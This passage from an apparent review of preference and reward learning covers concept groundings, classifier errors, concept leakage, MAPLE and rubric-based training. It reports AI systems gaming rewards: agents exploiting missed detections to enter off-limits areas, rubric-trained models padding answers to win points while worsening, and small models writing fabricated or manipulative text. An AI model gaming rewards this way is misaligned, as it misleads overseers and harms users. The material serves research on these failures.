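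For the notches, though, the limit gives very little information. If a step into a notch always succeeds but the walker thinks it always fails, D is 2, because the two sets of probabilities differ by 1 for moving and by 1 for staying put. With γ at 0.9 and R_max at 1, the limit is 180. But every policy's total reward lies between −10 and 10 under these conditions, so the gap cannot exceed 20 anyway. The formula adds information only if D is below about 0.22. The simulations are therefore better evidence of the problem than the formula.

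The researchers then showed 100 people replays of the same paths and asked whether each walker realised she could pass through notches and whether she preferred the pink goal. In the hardest case, 70 per cent identified the preference correctly, compared with 98 or 99 per cent in the other three. Participants' answers correlated more closely with the joint method's (0.97) than with the standard method's (0.76).

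The correlations compare only four cases, so the difference between them is weak evidence. The 70 per cent result is more convincing, because it is well above chance and the standard method gave the wrong answer. However, Rane and colleagues told participants in the instructions that walkers might not be paying attention to the notches, and mentioned notches in every question. The study shows that most people can allow for a known gap in someone's understanding, but they may not notice the gap without a hint. The researchers also told their program which feature the walkers might misunderstand, and they acknowledge that real settings contain countless more.

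Trajectory comparisons can go wrong in the same way. Suppose the ladder agent's user doesn't know that the crafting station can turn a plank into a ladder. She may choose every clip in which the agent fetches the broken ladder because she thinks the other clips show a failed attempt. A reward model trained on her choices would favour going into the storage area, even though she dislikes the agent doing so. Her mistake about planks wouldn't change what "stay out of the storage area" means, but she might not ask for it if she thought the task required going in.

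### Measuring the mismatch

In *Aligning Human and Robot Representations*, Bobu and colleagues explain that a person and a robot can witness the same events but receive different observations, o_H and o_R. Each reduces these to a representation of what matters for the task, φ_H(o_H) for the person and φ_R(o_R) for the robot. The person's demonstrations, corrections and comparisons depend on her representation, but the robot interprets them as if they depended on its own. Tien and colleagues' feeding robot is an extreme example, since its reward model's inputs did not include the food.

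Bobu and colleagues score how well the two representations match:

alignment = −min_F Σ ‖Fᵀφ_R(o_R) − φ_H(o_H)‖² − λ dim(Φ_R)

The first part measures how closely a combination of the robot's features, weighted by F, can reproduce the person's representation. The sum covers all the state sequences that the person and the robot might observe. The second part subtracts λ points for each number in the robot's representation, because irrelevant features make a learning program more likely to pick up misleading patterns.

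Suppose the ladder agent's user cares only about *in_storage_area*, λ is 0.1, and the agent is in the storage area in two of ten states. A perfect detector for this concept has no error and scores −0.1. If the agent has only *has_broken_ladder*, which is true in one of the two storage states and four of the others, the best weight is 0.2, the total error is 1.8, and the score is −1.9. The raw pictures contain 9,408 numbers, so they score −940.8 at best, even if some weighted combination of pixels reproduces the concept perfectly.

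Bobu and colleagues acknowledge that they have no practical way to find the best representation, partly because nobody can observe a user's φ_H directly. But their review includes experiments that calculated simpler versions of the error. In one, features that a person taught one at a time had a third of the error of raw observations. When the learned features were noisy, the error was about the same as for raw observations, so badly taught features can lose their whole advantage.

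People can also correct a robot's representation without naming anything. *What Matters to You?* (Tian, Xu and colleagues, 2023) presents RAPL, a method in which a person ranks sets of three videos. The rankings are used to adjust the last layer of an image-recognition network so that videos the person values similarly get similar representations. The robot then gets more reward the more closely its behaviour matches videos of preferred behaviour in the adjusted representation.

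In one simulated test, the robot had to push an object to a goal without entering an off-limits zone, much like the storage area. With 150 rankings from a simulated user, RAPL trained the robot about as well as the true reward did. An ordinary reward model trained on the same rankings gave high rewards to some behaviour the simulated user disliked. RAPL also used ten expert demonstrations to calculate its reward, so the two methods weren't compared on quite equal terms. Still, the result suggests that comparisons are more useful when the program first uses them to learn what matters to the user.

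### What training does to small mistakes

Training leads an agent to wherever the reward is highest, so a few mistakes in a grounding can change its behaviour completely. The figures below illustrate this with PRESCA's rewards, leaving out the penalty for each step. In Soni and colleagues' experiment, however, every trained agent obeyed the user.

As before, the agent earns 3 points before penalties on the broken-ladder route, which passes through two storage states, and 1 point on the plank route. It loses 2 points for each state the classifier flags.

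| Classifier's mistakes | Broken-ladder route | Plank route |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3 − 4 = −1 | 1 |
| Misses one storage state | 3 − 2 = 1 | 1 |
| Misses both storage states | 3 | 1 |
| Wrongly flags one state on the plank route | 3 − 4 = −1 | 1 − 2 = −1 |

If the classifier misses one storage state, the agent has no reason to prefer either route. If it misses both, the agent goes into the storage area. In the last row, both routes score less than doing nothing, which scores zero, so the best policy is to abandon the task unless the agent can go around the flagged state.

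A larger penalty solves only some of these problems. With a penalty of 5, the broken-ladder route earns −2 if the classifier misses one state, so the agent takes the plank route. If the classifier misses both, the broken-ladder route still earns 3. A false alarm on the plank route now subtracts 5 points instead of 2, which makes a detour worthwhile but also gives the agent less reason to do the task at all.

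A low error rate is less reassuring when the agent has many routes to try. Suppose the classifier misses 5 per cent of storage states at random, and there are ten separate routes through the storage area, each with two storage states. The chance that it misses at least one state is about 10 per cent on any given route, but 64 per cent across all ten. An agent that explores thoroughly will find a route with a miss if there is one. False alarms do less harm, because the agent can usually look for a plank route without one.

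### How agents exploit learned detectors

*End-to-End Robotic Reinforcement Learning without Reward Engineering* (Singh, Yang and colleagues, 2019) deals with this problem on real robots. A user supplies pictures of a finished task, such as a book on a shelf, and a classifier learns to recognise success. The reward is the log of the probability of success that the classifier assigns to the current picture. As with Tien and colleagues' reward models, training can take the robot into unfamiliar situations, which the classifier may mistake for success. Singh and colleagues say that preventing this completely would require negative examples covering the whole range of possible states, which no user can supply.

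One remedy is to keep asking the user for labels during training. At regular intervals, the robot shows her the picture to which the classifier gives the highest probability of success, out of those it has seen since the last question. If she says the task isn't finished, the picture becomes a negative example and the classifier is retrained. The robot learned to put books on a shelf, drape cloth over an object and push mugs onto a coaster, with 25 to 75 such questions per run and one to four hours of practice. Asking about the pictures the classifier was least sure of worked less well, because the aim was to find false successes, not to make the classifier accurate everywhere.

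When an agent should avoid a concept, it benefits if the classifier fails to detect that concept. PRESCA couldn't simply copy Singh and colleagues' rule by asking the user about the states that the classifier most confidently places outside the storage area, because nearly all of them really are outside. It would do better to train the agent, show the user the states on the route it chooses, and retrain the classifier if she finds a mistake.

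*Reinforcement Learning without Ground-Truth State* (2019) says that missed successes do less harm to learning than false ones, but it still tries to remove them to speed up training. Suppose a robot earns 1 point for each step in which it has reached its goal and 0 otherwise, with a discount factor γ of 0.9. A robot that stays at the goal forever earns a discounted total of 10. One that hasn't reached it yet can earn at most 9, because the first point arrives a step late. If the detector reports failure but the robot's estimate of its future reward is 9.5, the report is probably wrong, and the method leaves that step out of the training data. The method needs an accurate estimate, so it works best after the robot has learned a good deal.

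Another approach is to measure the detector's uncertainty. *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior* (2019) trains several classifiers to label each move good, unsafe or neutral. It averages their probabilities for each label and multiplies each average by a fixed reward for that label. In the ladder task, suppose three classifiers give both storage states probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.1. An agent relying on the third alone could miss both states. With the average of 0.6, the agent loses 1.2 points per state, so the broken-ladder route earns only 0.6 points and the plank route is better.

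But small probabilities add up on a long route. If each of the 16 states on a plank route has an average probability of 3 per cent, the agent loses 0.96 of the 1 point it would earn. Averaging also can't correct a mistake that all the classifiers share. If they learned from the same examples, all showing the agent near a broken ladder, they may all confidently miss the far end of the storage area.

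### Scores that carry more than their names suggest

A concept score can contain information unrelated to the concept's name. Researchers call this leakage and have studied it mainly in concept bottleneck models. *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (2025) describes these models as using predicted concepts to calculate an answer. The agents in Ye and colleagues' LICORICE have the same structure but use the predicted concepts to choose an action.

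The predictions are usually probabilities, which carry more information than yes-or-no labels. *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* (2021) demonstrates this with handwritten digits. The probability that a digit is a "4" depends on how far the image is from the boundary between fours and other digits. For example, a nine might get 0.2 and a zero 0.01. Neither is a four, but the model can use the difference to tell them apart when calculating its answer. The paper tests three remedies, including training the concept detector before choosing the task, and none prevents leakage completely. *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) also attributes leakage to using probabilities instead of yes-or-no labels.

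Leakage is hard to notice because the model can still recognise its concepts accurately and answer correctly. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) gives the example of a model whose score for "young" also encoded the name of a basketball team, because this helped it identify men. To detect leakage, the paper compares how well the learned scores and the true labels predict the answer, starting with the least relevant concepts. If the true labels of some irrelevant concepts predict the answer with 50 per cent accuracy and the learned scores do so with 80 per cent, the scores must contain extra information. Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods*, propose a measure based on information theory, which they tested mainly on synthetic data.

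Some leakage may be worth having. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) defines one form of it, task leakage, as

I(Ĉ; Y) > I(C; Y)

This means the learned score Ĉ carries more information about the answer Y than the true concept C does. According to the paper, some models become much worse at their task when they can use only the concepts. That is a good reason to allow extra information when the aim is a correct answer, especially if the list of concepts is incomplete.

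Leakage is more of a problem when someone uses a concept to give an instruction. If the score for "soft" also contains information about speed, a user who asks for a softer gait may get a slower one. PRESCA is less exposed to this because its classifier returns only true or false and learns from the user's labels before the agent starts training on the preference. RBA's attribute scores are continuous, so they could leak more easily.

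### Asking the user to check

Bobu and colleagues suggest that a robot should show the user examples with its own labels, so that she can correct its understanding before it acts. This can reveal all three faults, but only if the examples include the cases that matter. Suppose the storage area covers four of the grid's 49 cells, and the user checks 100 random states without finding a mistake. She can be 95 per cent confident that the overall error rate is below about 3 per cent. But only about eight of those states would show the agent in the storage area, so the classifier could still miss up to 31 per cent of storage states.

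The user would learn more by checking equal numbers of states that the classifier places inside and outside the area, especially outside states near its edge. She would still have to look at where the trained agent goes, because training may have led it to states that the classifier mislabels and her sample missed. On PRESCA's ten maps, she could watch one clip per map and say whether the agent entered the storage area.

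## Do language models already supply the shared vocabulary?

This teaching and checking may seem unnecessary to someone who uses language models every day, because she can ask a model what a storage area is and get a sensible answer without labeling 300 pictures of one.

Language models are trained on human writing, which uses "softly" to describe footsteps, voices and closing doors. They can follow requests that no designer foresaw, handle synonyms, and prompt a user to explain what she means by "safe". Their vocabulary covers nearly every word their users know, so it has far fewer gaps than a list written in advance. Models that accept images may also detect the storage area. GPT-4o labelled pictures poorly in Ye and colleagues' tests, but those tests date from 2024. On this view, most everyday words already have groundings, and nobody needs to build a list.

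Defenders of a concept list reply that a language model may interpret a word fluently even though nobody has tested whether it links the word to the right states. If the agent relies on one classifier for *in_storage_area*, someone can measure how many storage states it misses, correct it, and reuse it for the next user. An auditor can check ten concepts this way, but not every sentence users might type. A new version of the language model may also interpret the same sentence differently.

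A system can understand a request perfectly and still be unable to detect whether the agent has obeyed it. Much of the evidence makes more sense if we treat these as separate abilities.

### From a request to a set of weights

Mahmud, Nakamura and Zilberstein (2025), in *MAPLE*, use a language model to work out how much a user cares about each concept on an existing list. MAPLE values a trajectory τ as a weighted sum:

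ω(τ) = Σ ω_c × C(τ, c)

C(τ, c) is the degree to which the trajectory shows concept c, and ω_c is the weight of that concept for this user. In the route-planning test, the list has ten concepts, including time, safety, scenery and nearby charging stations. MAPLE finds the weights as follows:

1. The user describes the route she wants in ordinary language.
2. The language model reads her request and the list of concepts, and proposes several sets of weights.
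3. The program shows her two routes, chosen because the likely weights disagree about which she would prefer.
4. She picks one. She can also explain her choice, or say that the question is too hard.
5. The program updates the weights and asks again.

The update combines both kinds of feedback using Bayes' rule:

P(ω | choices, words) ∝ P(choices | ω) × P(ω | words)

The Bradley-Terry model supplies the first factor. The second is higher for weights close to those the language model proposed.

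One request in the test data describes a weekend drive with the family, which should be safe and scenic, with no need to hurry. Suppose the language model proposes two sets of weights for it and the program considers them equally likely. It then offers a coast road, which scores 6 for safety, 9 for scenery and 3 for speed, and a motorway, which scores 9, 2 and 9. (These numbers are invented.)

| Weights for safety, scenery, speed | Coast road | Motorway | Chance that she picks the coast road |
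|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5, 0.4, 0.1 | 6.9 | 6.2 | 67% |
| 0.7, 0.2, 0.1 | 6.3 | 7.6 | 21% |

If she picks the coast road, the probability of the first set rises from 50 to 76 per cent. If she then mentions that her car is electric, the language model can immediately give charging stations more weight. Comparisons alone would convey this only if the routes happened to differ in charging stations.

Mahmud and colleagues compared MAPLE with B-REX, a Bayesian method that learns from comparisons alone. MAPLE predicted a simulated user's preferences more accurately, especially after only a few comparisons, although B-REX began to catch up in route planning. The ratios between MAPLE's weights hardly changed with more comparisons, so the user's words had already determined most of them. This is good evidence that language models can translate everyday requests into concepts.

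The translation also depends on the model. These are the results after five answers in HomeGrid, a simulated household with five concepts, such as not putting bottles on the floor. "Extra cost" is how much worse the resulting behaviour is than the best possible behaviour.

| Method | Preferences predicted correctly | Extra cost |
|---|---|---|
| B-REX | 82% | 1.40 |
| MAPLE with Mistral 7B | 92% | 0.67 |
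| MAPLE with Mistral Large 2 | 85% | 0.55 |
| MAPLE with GPT-4o | 87% | 0.89 |
| MAPLE with GPT-4o mini | 83% | 3.90 |

GPT-4o mini gave badly wrong weights for some requests, and the agent then behaved much worse than one trained without any language, even though the predictions were about as accurate. Models newer than these 2024 ones would probably make fewer such mistakes. But a person could have found the mistakes by reading five numbers, and a finite list makes that kind of audit possible.

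A language model can also help the agent avoid asking questions that the user can't answer. In route planning, the simulated user could answer 43 per cent of the most informative questions. This rose to 58 per cent when Gemini 1.5 Pro screened the questions using the user's earlier remarks about difficulty.

MAPLE does not show that the list is unnecessary. Mahmud and colleagues assume that developers can easily obtain data to train the scorers for concepts such as safety and scenery. They treat requests that need a concept outside the list as "beyond the scope" of the paper, and suggest teaching new concepts from a few examples, citing PRESCA. They also did not test MAPLE with real users.

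### Rewards for choosing a subtask and carrying it out

In Rescue World, one of the simulations that Qian and colleagues use, an agent collects and delivers supplies. The user wants it to deliver all supplies of one type before starting on another, and to avoid hazardous zones while carrying something. The state doesn't record what the agent delivered last, so an ordinary reward cannot express the preference about delivery order.

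Qian and colleagues therefore have GPT-4o write two reward functions. The first, r_H(o⁻, s, o), scores the choice of subtask o in state s after the agent has finished subtask o⁻. It could give a point whenever both subtasks involve the same type of supply. The second, r_L(s, o, a), scores each action a during subtask o, so it can penalise entering a hazardous zone on the way to a delivery. GPT-4o writes eight candidates at a time. The program discards any whose code is invalid, trains policies on the others, and keeps the policies that complete the task.

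Thirty people, 15 for each of two simulations, watched videos of the agents and rated from 1 to 5 how well the behaviour matched a written preference. They did not know which method had produced each video.

| Preference | Two rewards | One reward |
|---|---|---|
| Deliver one type of supply at a time | 4.76 | 2.42 |
| Rescue World overall | 4.64 | 3.46 |
| Chop the vegetables in a given order | 4.47 | 1.70 |

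The two methods got similar ratings for avoiding hazards, probably because the state already shows whether the agent is carrying anything.

GPT-4o wrote the code in both conditions, so the difference mainly reflects what the code could refer to. When writing a single reward for Rescue World, GPT-4o often invented variables for the last item delivered, although the simulator had none. In the kitchen, a single reward could in principle express the chopping order, but the code had to work out from coordinates whether the agent was chopping an onion, and only one candidate got this right. Once the researchers supplied a subtask called "chop onion", the code only had to name it. GPT-4o needed people to provide such groundings, though it apparently had no difficulty understanding the request.

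The researchers wrote the preferences themselves, so the study doesn't show whether the method satisfies people's own wishes. It also compared few policies. In the kitchen, one of the ten candidates that completed the task with a single reward counted as successful.

### Scoring answers on named qualities

When the agent is itself a language model, its behaviour is text, and a grounding is a scorer for a quality such as honesty. *Interpretable Reward Modeling with Active Concept Bottlenecks* builds a reward model from ten such scorers:

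r(x, y) = Σ w_k(x) × c_k(x, y)

Here x is the user's prompt, y is the answer, and c_k is the answer's score on quality k. The weight w_k depends on the prompt, so correctness can count for more for a tax question than for a bedtime story. The ten qualities are helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity, verbosity, instruction following, truthfulness, honesty, safety and readability. The model scores two answers on all ten and uses the Bradley-Terry formula to predict which the user will prefer.

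To train a scorer, someone has to say which of two answers is better on that quality. Labelling every pair on ten qualities would be expensive, so the method asks for the label with the highest expected information gain:

gain = H(average prediction) − average of H(each prediction)

H measures uncertainty in bits, and the averages are over versions of the model that fit the labels so far. Suppose one version gives a 90 per cent probability that answer A is more honest, and another gives 10 per cent. Their average is 50 per cent, which has an uncertainty of 1 bit, but each version alone has only 0.47 bits. The label's expected gain is the difference, about 0.53 bits of information about which version is right. If both versions give 50 per cent, the gain is zero, because the label wouldn't help to choose between them.

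The test used UltraFeedback, a collection of about 64,000 prompts, each with four answers drawn from a pool of 17 language models. The scorers learned faster from labels chosen by this rule than from labels chosen at random, but asking for the labels whose predictions varied most didn't help much.

However, GPT-4o supplied all the labels for the ten qualities, and the researchers calculated the overall preferences from those labels, so the qualities were bound to explain the preferences. The experiment shows how to learn a given list efficiently, but not whether the list covers what people care about.

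When the researchers switched from Llama 2 to the newer Llama 3 for reading the answers, Llama 3's internal representations already correlated strongly with the ten qualities, and extra labels hardly helped. The researchers suggest this is probably because Llama 3 had seen UltraFeedback during training, though it could also mean that newer models come with such concepts built in. Either way, since the labels came from GPT-4o, the correlation is evidence that Llama 3 agrees with GPT-4o, not that either agrees with people.

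### What a word does to the output

In *Uncovering Gaps in How Humans and LLMs Interpret Subjective Language*, Jones, Patrawala and Steinhardt (2025) tested whether words affect language models as people expect. They estimated how each of a few hundred phrases changes a model's output and looked for pairs with similar effects. Human annotators then marked the pairs whose similarity they would not expect. For those pairs, the model wrote texts with and without the first phrase in its instructions, and GPT-4 judged which text fitted the second phrase better.

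When Llama 3 8B was asked to write something "enthusiastic", GPT-4 judged the result more dishonest than the plain version 97 per cent of the time. Its enthusiastic article about the James Webb Space Telescope's latest findings, for example, announced the detection of water vapour in the Martian atmosphere. Mistral 7B's "witty" texts were more disrespectful than its plain ones 98 per cent of the time.

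Misunderstandings like these can also affect training. In Constitutional AI, a method from Anthropic, a language model edits its own answers to fit written principles and then trains on the edited versions. Jones and colleagues took phrases from the principles Anthropic published for its Claude models. When Mistral 7B edited answers to promote one of these phrases, the "value of freedom", the answers became more manipulative 85 per cent of the time.

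These figures come from the worst pairs the search found and from two small models released by 2024, so they don't measure how often current models misread ordinary words. But both models would surely have given an acceptable definition of "enthusiastic", so their failures support the claim that a fluent reading needs testing. The study also shows that such testing can require fairly little labeling, since people had to label only 1,260 of about 27,000 possible pairs of phrases.

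### Training on written criteria

Developers now often train language models on rubrics, which are lists of criteria for judging an answer. A second language model, the grader, reads the answer and decides whether it meets each criterion. If all the criteria are things the answer should do, the reward is usually

R = Σ w_i s_i / Σ w_i

where s_i is 1 if the answer meets criterion i and 0 otherwise, and w_i is the criterion's weight. This is close to what Kambhampati and colleagues proposed, because people can read and correct the criteria. But it leaves the groundings to the grader's reading of each sentence.

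Rubrics can work well. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026), rubric training raised a small model's score on a writing benchmark from 49 to 65. Two other language models, comparing the texts without a rubric, preferred the trained model's writing in nearly every pair. They also preferred its answers in dialogue, though only narrowly in one case.

But graders do misread criteria, and training increases the number of answers that benefit from these errors. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained a model on medical and scientific questions with either a weak or a strong grader. Every 25 training steps, they measured the share of criteria newly marked as met by the grader that three stronger models unanimously rejected.

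| Grader | Medicine | Science |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini (weak) | 39%, rising to 65% | 63%, rising to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B (strong) | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

In 36 per cent of the mistakes, the grader accepted an answer that met only part of a criterion. For example, it might pass an answer that names a medicine but omits the dose. In another 35 per cent, it gave credit for something the answer only implied or left out, and in the remaining 29 per cent, it accepted a related idea or topic in place of the required one. The weak grader made about seven times as many mistakes as the strong one, but the three kinds occurred in nearly the same proportions. Better models therefore greatly reduce the problem, which favours relying on them, but an error rate of a fifth of new credits is still high.

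### When the answer meets the criteria but gets worse

A correct grader does not guarantee a good answer. Mahmoud and colleagues had the three stronger models compare a model's medical answers before and after it was trained with the strong grader. They chose the trained model's answers on 86 per cent of prompts when given the rubric, but chose the untrained model's answers on 78 per cent without it. On a seven-point scale, the trained model's answers gained about 1 point for completeness but lost 0.9 for factual correctness and 2.9 for conciseness.

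About 90 per cent of the weight in these rubrics went to things an answer should contain, and only 9 per cent to accuracy or to things it should avoid. Listing useful facts is easier than listing all the ways an answer can mislead. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) also describes models that pad their answers to satisfy criteria about completeness, which is another example of the gap in the vocabulary.

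*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* attributes much of the problem to adding up the points. On medical questions, training raised a small model's rubric score from 27 to 32. But its score on separate criteria, which doctors wrote to check whether the answer gets the important decision right, fell from 54 to 26. In reply to "My baby has a fever", the trained model wrote almost 11,000 characters and failed both of the doctors' criteria.

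The researchers could see the incentive before any training. Mentioning a specific item without discussing it raised the reward by 7.3 points on average, whereas deleting the key advice cost only 0.9. They then grouped the criteria so that an answer earned a group's points only if it met every criterion in the group. Suppose a rubric has ten equal criteria, four of them about the emergency and six about other matters, in two groups of three:

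| Answer | Points added up | Points by group |
|---|---|---|
| Meets everything except "call an ambulance" | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| Meets only the four emergency criteria | 0.4 | 0.4 |

Grouping narrows the gap, but the answer that never mentions an ambulance still scores higher. In the experiment, grouping the criteria without changing their wording recovered about a third of the loss on the doctors' criteria. Having the grader give one score for the whole list recovered nearly 40 per cent. The full method, which also rewrites each group and adds a condition that cancels the group's points, scored 37, well below the untrained model's 54. Shortening the answers by 42 per cent made almost no difference.

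These medical results are evidence against relying on a list alone, because comparisons without a rubric revealed harm that the rubric score did not show. But a language model's overall judgement is not a reliable standard either. When the two judges in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* compared scientific answers without a rubric, one preferred the untrained model in 1 per cent of pairs and the other in 90 per cent.

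### Who should write the criteria?

If language models already know what people want, they should be able to write the rubrics. *RubricBench* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 1,147 pairs of answers with known human preferences. The pairs were chosen to be difficult, and in many of them the worse answer was longer or better formatted. People wrote criteria for each pair from the instruction alone. Language models then chose between the answers with no criteria, with their own criteria, or with the human ones.

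| Judge | No criteria | Its own criteria | Human criteria |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 40% | 47% | 73% |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 39% | 58% | 85% |
| GPT-5.1 | 52% | 55% | 83% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 57% | 60% | 83% |

Guessing would score 50 per cent. The last column supports the view that language models can ground ordinary words, because the judges applied criteria they had never seen, without training on labelled examples. The middle column is the best evidence against leaving the whole job to them. The newer models improved on GPT-4o mini, but human criteria still added 22 to 28 points. Models released since March 2026 may have narrowed the gap.

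The generated criteria often missed the point of a request. One user asked what the savings would be on "120000 for 30 year", without giving an interest rate. The human criteria required the answer to ask for the rate, but the generated ones checked the arithmetic and so favoured an answer that assumed 3 per cent. Across five generation methods, between 54 and 76 per cent of the generated criteria matched nothing on the human lists. *RubricRAG* (2026) reports a similar weakness in generated medical criteria, which captured the general intent but missed finer clinical points. Showing the model human-written criteria for similar questions helped.

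Judges made mistakes even when they had the right criteria. One noted that an answer lacked the complete code the criteria required, but chose it anyway because it explained the problem better. Zhang and colleagues suggest marking which criteria are binding, much as a reward machine can end an episode as soon as the agent breaks a rule.

Gemini 3 Flash stayed at about 57 per cent however many criteria it generated, but it reached 75 per cent with two criteria drawn at random from the human list. A user who can name what matters to her may therefore do better by writing down two requirements than by having a language model guess twenty.
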